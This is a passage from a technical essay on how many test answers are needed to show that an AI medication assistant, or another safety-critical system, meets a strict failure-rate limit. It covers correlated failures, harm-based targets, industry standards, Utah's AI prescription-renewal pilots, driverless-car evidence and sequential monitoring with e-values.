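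Suppose the hospital is 95% sure that the old version's failure rate is at most 1 in 50,000. The last three updates did not make the assistant worse, so the rule for past successes gives a probability of 4/5 that the next one will not either. The chance that at least one of these two assumptions is wrong is at most 5% + 20% = 25%, so the hospital can be at least 75% sure that the new version's failure rate is also at most 1 in 50,000. Under the conservative method, the new version then needs to give about 23,100 correct answers for the hospital to be 95% confident that its failure rate is within the limit of 1 in 10,000.

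This saves less than a quarter of the original test, and the 4/5 figure is optimistic. Knowing that three updates did no harm requires tests large enough to detect a change in a very low failure rate. The OpenAI study of successive GPT-5 versions showed that one kind of failure can triple while another halves, so a developer's claim that a model is better overall is weak evidence that it is no worse on medication questions.

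### Why separate systems fail together

Another way to reach a strict target is to use several systems that check one another. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each of three programs fails on 1 run in a million and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on about 3 runs in 10¹². At one run per second, the chance of failure in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

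Independence is hard to justify because some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood and Strigini point out that if one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail too. This holds even if the teams never communicate.

The effect has a simple formula. Let θ(x) be the probability that a model fails on question x, and let p be the average of θ(x) over all questions. If two models find the same questions difficult but otherwise fail independently, both fail on question x with probability θ(x)². The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so

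P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

Suppose two models each fail half the time on the same 2% of questions and never on the rest. Each has a failure rate of 1%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01% of questions, but they both fail on 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5%. Almost all of that 0.5% comes from the variance in failure probability across questions.

If the models find different questions difficult, the variance becomes a covariance, which can be zero or negative. Two models can therefore fail together less often than independence predicts if each is strong where the other is weak. The hospital should look for a second system with different weaknesses, which matter more than a different supplier.

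How much a second model would help the medication assistant depends heavily on how failures are spread across questions. The patchy version described earlier has weak points on 1 question in 1,000 and fails on those 10% of the time, for an overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000. A second model with the same weak points would fail together with it on 1 question in 100,000, a tenfold improvement. If both models instead had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on every question, they would fail together on only 1 in 100 million.

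### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a program they had already tested extensively.

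Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 1 in 1,400. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

By their counts, a randomly chosen pair of programs failed together on about 1 case in 77,000, whereas independent failures would give about 1 in 2.7 million. Adding a second program therefore made failure about 54 times rarer, a large gain but far less than independence would have given.

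Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in understanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Students from both universities made the shared mistakes, so working in different places did not prevent them.

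Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one problem, and the programs were short and mostly written by programmers with little professional experience. They answered critics of the experiment in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, and Butler and Finelli report that other experiments confirmed the result. In a later analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggest that minor differences in how teams develop their programs would do little to reduce shared failures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini nevertheless find clear evidence, in their review *Modelling software design diversity*, that using several versions brings some increase in reliability over using one.

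Cost used to be the main practical objection to N-version programming. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with writing many versions from one specification. But if the same model writes every version, the versions may well contain the same errors in interpreting the specification.

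### A second model or a human reviewer

Language models also share errors, as the studies of model judges showed. Each of the three judges that Hossain and colleagues tested was wrong on 7–9% of judgements. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong together about 0.05% of the time. The actual rate was roughly 0.4%, which is 7.7 times as high. Requiring all three to agree would still have removed most errors.

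Two models that are both wrong may give different answers, so the hospital can catch some errors by referring every disagreement to a pharmacist. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If that holds for the patchy assistant and a second model with the same weak points, the rate of shared errors that go unreviewed falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 170,000. The 60% comes from multiple-choice questions, however, and models may agree more or less often when they write their own answers.

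A human reviewer may have different weaknesses from a model, but people make mistakes too. In the SQL study, two experts disagreed on 2.1% of answers. If every answer had one correct verdict, their average error rate was at least 1%, and it was higher if they were both wrong about any of the answers they agreed on. Knight and Leveson's programmers named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as difficult. A second pharmacist may therefore make mistakes on the same questions as the first.

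The order of work also matters. A pharmacist who reads a confident false answer before forming an opinion may accept it, which is the danger NIST describes. The hospital could ask pharmacists to answer first and compare afterwards, although this takes more time. To learn how much protection a review gives, the hospital would have to measure how many of the assistant's errors its own pharmacists catch.

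### Claims for a combined system

Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot establish independence at very low failure rates. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who took that test result as proof of independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of 1,000.

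Some ways of combining the evidence are safer. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three layers of protection for AI agents, each responsible for a different kind of safety. One failed layer makes the agent unsafe. If each layer fails at most 1 time in 1,000, the chance that any fails is at most 3 in 1,000, whether or not the failures are independent.

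In the hospital, a false answer does harm only if the assistant gives it and the checker misses it. Without any assumption about dependence, the only safe claim is that both fail no more often than the more reliable of the two. A stronger claim needs the conditional probability:

P(both fail) = P(assistant is wrong) × P(checker misses it, given that the assistant is wrong)

Testing the assistant and the checker separately appears to require far fewer answers than testing them together. To show with 95% overall confidence that at most 1 in 10,000 confident answers is false and gets past the checker, the hospital could split the limit into 1 in 1,000 for the assistant and 1 in 10 for the checker. If it also splits the 5% risk evenly, it needs 3,688 confident answers with no errors and 36 false answers, all caught by the checker. Testing the two together needs 29,956 answers.

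Finding 36 real errors is difficult. Even if the assistant is wrong once in 1,000 answers, that takes about 36,000 checks, which is more than the direct test requires. Planted errors are easier to obtain but may be easier to catch. An older version of the assistant is probably a better source of errors, as long as the new version still makes the same kinds of mistake.

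## Assurance targets, staged release and monitoring

So far we have assumed the hospital's limit of 1 false answer per 10,000 confident ones. We can use statistics to test whether a system meets a limit, but the choice of limit depends on how much harm the hospital is prepared to accept.

### From tolerable harm to a failure rate

Suppose staff receive N confident answers a year, a share q of the false ones causes a certain kind of harm, and the hospital will tolerate an average of H such cases a year. The highest acceptable failure rate is then

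H / (N · q)

A single figure for all harm would count a rash the same as a death, so the hospital should do the calculation for each level of severity and adopt the strictest result. With 800,000 confident answers a year and invented figures for the rest, it might get:

| Harm | Share of false answers that cause it | Tolerable average | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 1 in 20 | 8 a year | 1 in 5,000 |
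| Lasting | 1 in 400 | 1 every 5 years | 1 in 10,000 |
| Death | 1 in 4,000 | 1 every 40 years | 1 in 8,000 |

Lasting harm sets the limit here. The tolerable figures are averages, so an assistant exactly at the limit still has an 18% chance of causing lasting harm in any one year. If staff ask the assistant twice as many questions, the same tolerance allows only 1 false answer in 20,000.

The shares in the second column are the weakest part of the calculation. The hospital can't learn the share for lasting harm from its own incidents, since it expects only one such incident every five years. Pharmacists could instead review past false answers and judge what each would have done to the patient. But the share also depends on how often staff notice an error before acting on it, and they will probably notice fewer errors as they come to trust the assistant. If 1 in 100 false answers caused lasting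 harm, the limit would be 1 in 40,000, and a test with no failures would need about 119,800 confident answers instead of 29,956.

An alternative is to assign a numerical loss to every kind of harm and limit the expected total. If losses are heavy-tailed, the expected total may have no usable estimate, so it is safer to set a separate limit for each level of severity.

### No worse than current practice

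Many people would accept an AI system that makes no more mistakes than the workers who do the job now. With this target, we don't have to say how many injuries are tolerable, but we do have to measure those workers' error rate on the same questions and with the same oracle.

Such measurements are often missing. In Utah, Doctronic's AI system is renewing prescriptions as part of a pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) argues that requiring the system to consult patients' full health records would hold it to a standard that several existing services do not meet. Pharmacists in most states may issue some emergency refills from dispensing records alone, and online clinics renew prescriptions for patients they have never met. The memorandum concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and because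 missing information matters most for the chronic conditions that the pilot covers. It gives no error rate for any of these services, and notes that precise national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are limited.

Measuring the human rate can take more work than testing against a fixed limit. Suppose the hospital checks 30,000 answers from its pharmacists and finds 15 false ones, a rate of 1 in 2,000. The true rate could be lower, so a cautious hospital would use the lower confidence limit, about 1 in 3,600. If it divides its 5% risk of error evenly between the two measurements, the assistant then needs about 13,200 correct answers in a row. Matching more accurate pharmacists would be harder to demonstrate. If they had made only 3 mistakes, the lower limit would be about 1 in 48,500, and the assistant would need about 179,000 correct answers in a row.

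A comparison should also cover what happens when nobody answers. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to not taking medicines as prescribed, and argues that easier renewals could prevent some of this harm. An absolute limit on false answers ignores such benefits, but a comparative target can justify a system that does as much harm as current practice.

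### Target values in aviation and industry

Aviation sets its targets by severity, as in the hospital's table. Guidance for large passenger aircraft gives the highest acceptable average probability of a failure per flight hour:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly reduced safety margins | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
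| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, uses four safety integrity levels (SILs), each covering a range of dangerous failure rates. For a safety function that has to act at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard limits the probability of failure each time. For one that acts more often or continuously, it limits dangerous failures per hour.

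| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Even the lowest level is hard to confirm by running the software. To be 99% confident of fewer than one failure in 100,000 hours, an assessor needs about 460,000 hours without a failure, or 53 years for a single copy. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* is a textbook chapter on evaluating software from its record in use. It concludes that the conditions for such a claim, including unchanged software and a perfect means of detecting failures, make the standard's guidance on these records almost unusable for software.

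Aviation's 10⁻⁹ figure applies to a function of the aircraft as a whole. For software, the DO-178 standard prescribes how engineers must specify, develop and check the program, and requires more work when a failure would be worse, but engineers do not have to demonstrate a failure rate for the code itself.

These figures also do not carry over from hours to answers. The medication assistant gives about 91 confident answers an hour, and

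failures per hour = answers per hour × failure rate per answer

A limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would therefore allow 1 false answer in 91 billion. We have to compare the hospital's limit of 10⁻⁴ per answer with the standard's hourly limits, because the column for failures per demand, where it would fall in the SIL 3 range, is for functions that act at most once a year. At the hospital's limit, the assistant gives about 0.009 false answers per hour, roughly 900 times the SIL 1 limit. Most of those are harmless, and the standard counts only dangerous failures. If we count only the answers that cause lasting harm, the rate is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, still more than twice the SIL 1 limit.

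### Levy and Perl's two stages

In Levy and Perl's procedure, an authority sets the acceptable failure probability before testers check whether a system meets it. They want the authority to make that choice publicly, and they compare it to setting a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some accidents in return for mobility. A developer who sets the limit instead, for example by picking a release threshold, makes the same value judgement privately.

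They also suggest a risk budget, which divides the overall limit among conditions according to how often each occurs. The hospital could allot half of its 1 in 10,000 to common drugs, which account for 99% of confident answers, and half to rare drugs. Common drugs would have a limit of about 1 in 19,800 and rare drugs 1 in 200. If the hospital also splits its 5% risk of error, it needs about 73,000 correct answers on common drugs and 736 on rare drugs. This takes more than twice as much testing as a single overall limit, but it guarantees that the test covers rare drugs.

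The second stage is less convincing. Levy and Perl propose using two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes an input that a neural network classifies correctly, makes many small random changes to it, and for each one records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong class. It then tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforming them first if necessary. If they do, it uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a score would cross a failure threshold. gRoMA averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

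The normality test mostly examines the middle of the distribution, while a very low failure rate depends on the far tail. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the changed inputs causes a confident misclassification, and the scores of the rest are normally distributed, with a 1 in a billion chance of crossing the threshold. A sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none of the bad inputs. The scores will then usually pass the test, and the fitted curve will give a failure rate of around 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times too low. Without the curve, 1,000 trials with no failures support a limit of only 1 in 334, so any lower figure depends on the assumption about the tail.

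Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. They also report that scores from language models often fail the normality test when the changes are typing errors. They defend their approach with an experiment in which RoMA estimated a model's robustness at 94.44% and the true value was 94.61%. That estimate is accurate for a common event, but the difference of 0.17 percentage points is 17 times the hospital's limit.

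Their worked example, an automatic braking system, has two further problems. Its target is 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, but the test measures a probability per changed image. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour, so the two figures can differ by that factor. Hoeffding's inequality also requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ trials for a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, which would take more than five times the age of the universe at one trial a second.

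gRoMA's most serious gap for confident errors is that it starts only from inputs the network already gets right, so a drug question that the assistant always answers falsely would never enter the calculation. These gaps do not undermine the first stage. An authority can still set the limit as Levy and Perl suggest, and testers can use random questions and an exact binomial bound to check whether the assistant stays within it. That bound needs no assumption about the shape of the tail.

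### What the law requires

Levy and Perl state that no major legal framework for AI specifies an acceptable failure rate or how to verify it. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring one. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which providers must declare in the instructions for use. Providers must therefore have a threshold, but the Act lets them choose the number.

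These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

In the United States, NIST's risk management framework is voluntary and lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance. Older laws still apply to particular uses. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. But Utah waived its requirements for the pilot, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

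Utah allows a second company, Legion, to renew certain psychiatric prescriptions with AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physicians to agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. These thresholds limit observed disagreement in small batches, but they come without a confidence level, so they do not bound the underlying disagreement rate.

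### Utah's staged release

A staged release starts with few users and a human check on every output, then adds users and reduces the checking as evidence accumulates. It suits systems whose failure rate testers can't establish beforehand, because a bad system's failures will probably show up while they can still do little damage.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement names measures such as the rate at which physicians agree with the AI, but sets no value that the system must reach.

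Medical Economics (2026) reports that physicians review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, but the agreement specifies 250 patients in total, and Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same figure. Reviewing 250 decisions per class would provide much stronger evidence, because 250 patients across about 190 approved drugs is little more than one patient per drug on average.

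Even perfect results in these batches would leave fairly high failure rates possible. The table treats each patient as one independent renewal.

| Batch | 95% upper bound if no decision is wrong |
|---|---|
| First 250 | 1 in 84 |
| Next 1,000 | 1 in 334 |
| Both together | 1 in 418 |

Legion's thresholds are easier to meet than they look. More than 98% agreement on 250 requests allows up to four disagreements. A system that physicians would disagree with 2% of the time in the long run has a 44% chance of passing. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% would allow only one disagreement in the batch. The second threshold allows up to nine disagreements in 1,000, while showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would allow only four.

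Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports Doctronic's first results. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Neither the 91% nor the 97% would meet Legion's first threshold. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

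The 97% also depends on a lenient standard, since approval by either physician counts as agreement. If each physician independently approved 20% of inappropriate renewals, this rule would pass 36% of them. However, a request for more information does not prove that a renewal was wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that Doctronic's analyses rated the disagreements as no more than a "minor-to-moderate risk".

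Physicians judged that the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to a person, and Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it can tune the system to approve more. This would save physicians' time but change the release threshold, so the reviews collected so far would no longer describe the system in use.

The agreement's step from the first phase to the second is also large. After 250 renewals with no mistake, the upper bound is 1 in 84, so the next 1,000 patients could receive about 12 inappropriate renewals before anyone reviews them. A more cautious rule would be to make each new batch only as large as the total reviewed so far. After n correct answers, the upper bound is about 3/n, so the next n answers should contain at most about three false ones on average. Starting with 1,000 answers that a pharmacist checks in advance, the hospital would pass 29,956 after five doublings.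 It would still have to check every answer, but staff could benefit from the assistant earlier while the possible harm stays small.

Full review in the first stage can make later stages look safer than they are, because a pharmacist stops most false answers before they reach a patient. When that review ends, a larger share of false answers causes harm, even if the assistant's failure rate stays the same.

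Release can also be staged by how much harm a mistake could do. Utah's list of drugs left out controlled substances, injectables and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the program's suspension, protesting that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. In early May the policy memorandum proposed removing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list and having the AI ask about signs of bleeding before it renews certain blood thinners. The state was tightening its rules where a mistake could do the most harm, in response to expert concern rather than observed failures.

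Evidence from one stage may be of little use in judging the next if the task changes. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah added three pilots in October 2026, one of which lets AI issue first prescriptions for acne. A good record on renewals is weak evidence of how well AI will handle first prescriptions, because a first prescription requires a diagnosis, while a renewal continues a treatment a clinician has already chosen.

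### Driverless cars

Driverless cars show how much a staged release can do to prove a very low failure rate. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far the cars must drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The American road death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

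In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) replied that RAND's figure ignores what engineers know before the road test. They applied conservative Bayesian inference, which takes one prior belief and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, perhaps because a simple, well-verified backup can always bring the car to a stop. The assessor needs only 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million, far more than RAND's figure.

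Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, one death would raise the lower figure from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, because their worst case allows for cars that almost never kill anyone, and a death makes such cars very unlikely. The classical test would need 435 million miles with one death and 578 million with two. Both methods also assume that the death rate stays constant, although companies keep updating the software during the test.

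Deaths are so rare that companies also report more common events. Zhao and colleagues warn against measuring safety by how often human drivers take over from the software. A company can lower that rate without making its cars safer, and safety drivers who trust the car may intervene too late. Crashes are a better measure because they are harmful in themselves.

Waymo's researchers published a large comparison of this kind in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 (Kusano and colleagues). It covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver, up to January 2025. It counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with human crash rates in the same cities, adjusting for where the cars drove and for human crashes missing from official records. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the human benchmark. Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result depends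 on those adjustments, but small errors in the benchmark are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

The same miles provide almost no evidence about deaths alone. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so even a fleet no safer than people would have a 54% chance of recording none. The result also depends on which deaths count as failures. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. The Waymo was not at fault, but the national rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this death. With one death, the classical test requires nearly eight times the distance in the study.

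Waymo's fleet has driven much further since then, and readers can judge a newer total the same way. Each additional death adds roughly 150 million miles to the distance the fleet needs to drive. A lower overall crash rate also would not show that every fault is rare, as the 2026 recalls over construction zones and closed freeway lanes demonstrated.

### Monitoring that allows constant checking

Operators want to check a deployed system's results every day, but an ordinary 95% test is valid for only one look. E-values allow repeated looks. An e-value is a running score of the evidence against a hypothesis. It starts at 1 and rises or falls like the money of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the score's expected value never rises above 1, so the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often operators look.

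The hospital can use one e-value to decide on full release. The hypothesis to defeat is that the failure rate is at or above 1 in 10,000. Each correct answer multiplies the score by about 1.00009, each false one divides it by 10, and the assistant passes when the score reaches 20. (These factors come from comparing the limit with a rate ten times lower.)

| False answers so far | Answers needed with the e-value | Answers needed under a fixed plan |
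|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 33,300 | 29,956 |
| 1 | about 58,900 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | about 84,500 | about 63,000 |

The fixed plans need fewer answers, but the hospital has to commit to one before the test. As calculated earlier, moving from one plan to the next after each false answer raises the risk of passing a bad assistant from 5% to about 9.4%. With the e-value, the hospital can continue testing after a false answer and the risk stays at 5%.

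A second e-value can watch for deterioration after release. The hypothesis is now that the assistant still meets its limit. Pharmacists check a random sample of confident answers, and each false one multiplies the score by 5, while each correct one multiplies it by 0.9996. If the score reaches 20, the hospital stops showing answers directly to staff and sends every question to a pharmacist until it finds the cause. Starting from a score of 1, this happens if the sample contains

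- 2 false answers within about the first 560,
- 3 within about 4,600,
- 4 within about 8,600, or
- 5 within about 12,600.

The alarm comes sooner when pharmacists check a larger sample. In the earlier example, a new cancer unit raised the failure rate to about 1 in 1,700. Detecting this increase takes about 6,500 checked answers on average, starting from a score of 1. If pharmacists check 1% of the confident answers, or 8,000 a year, the alarm comes after nearly ten months, during which the system gives about 390 false answers. If they check 10%, it comes after about 30 days and 39 false answers, but the checks take about 6,700 hours a year.

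A long record of correct answers delays the alarm. After 30,000 correct answers, the e-value has shrunk to about 6 in a million, so the assistant would have to do very badly to raise it to the alarm threshold of 20. The hospital can avoid this by starting a new e-value each month. That creates twelve chances of a false alarm a year, so the hospital needs a threshold of 240 instead of 20 to keep the yearly risk at 5%.

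Operators may also want to adjust the confidence threshold as checked answers come in. Ordinary conformal guarantees, even those that hold with 95% probability, cover a single calibration set of fixed size. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) proves that if the set keeps growing and the user recalibrates each time, the true risk will exceed the target again and again. The paper adds a safety margin so that, with 95% probability, every threshold in the sequence meets the target. The margin shrinks as data accumulate, at the fastest rate that preserves this guarantee.

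For a joint target of 1 in 10,000, their formula releases no answers until the hospital has about 72,400 calibration questions. A single calibration with a 95% guarantee needs 29,956, so the freedom to recalibrate at any time more than doubles the number of questions needed at the start. The guarantee also assumes that the questions keep coming from the same distribution, or that the operator knows exactly how it has changed.

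Statistical monitors react only after failures occur, so Levy and Perl recommend a separate check that detects when conditions leave the certified range and switches to a safe fallback. For the medication assistant, this could be a list of the drugs in the test, with a rule that refers questions about any other drug to a pharmacist. Such a rule would have referred the cancer unit's questions from the first day.

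### Errors that nobody reports

Hospitals and regulators often rely on incident reports instead of random checks because reports cost almost nothing. Doctronic must tell the state about complaints and any patient harm it becomes aware of. After about three months, the state wrote on its status page that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

The value of such a record depends on r, the share of failures that someone notices and reports. N uses with no reports give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/(N · r), instead of 3/N. For confident errors, r is especially low because nothing in the text warns the reader. Suppose the hospital's staff report 1 in 20 false answers. An assistant at the limit gives about 7 false answers a month, and there is a 72% chance that nobody reports any of them. Reports may become rarer as the assistant gets worse, if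 staff have come to trust it and stopped checking.

The hospital can estimate r from its random checks by counting how many of the false answers pharmacists find had already led to a report. This estimate will be rough for years. If pharmacists find 10 false answers and staff had reported one of them, the 95% interval for the reporting share runs from 0.3% to 45%. Until the hospital knows more, it should investigate each report but estimate the failure rate from the random sample alone.
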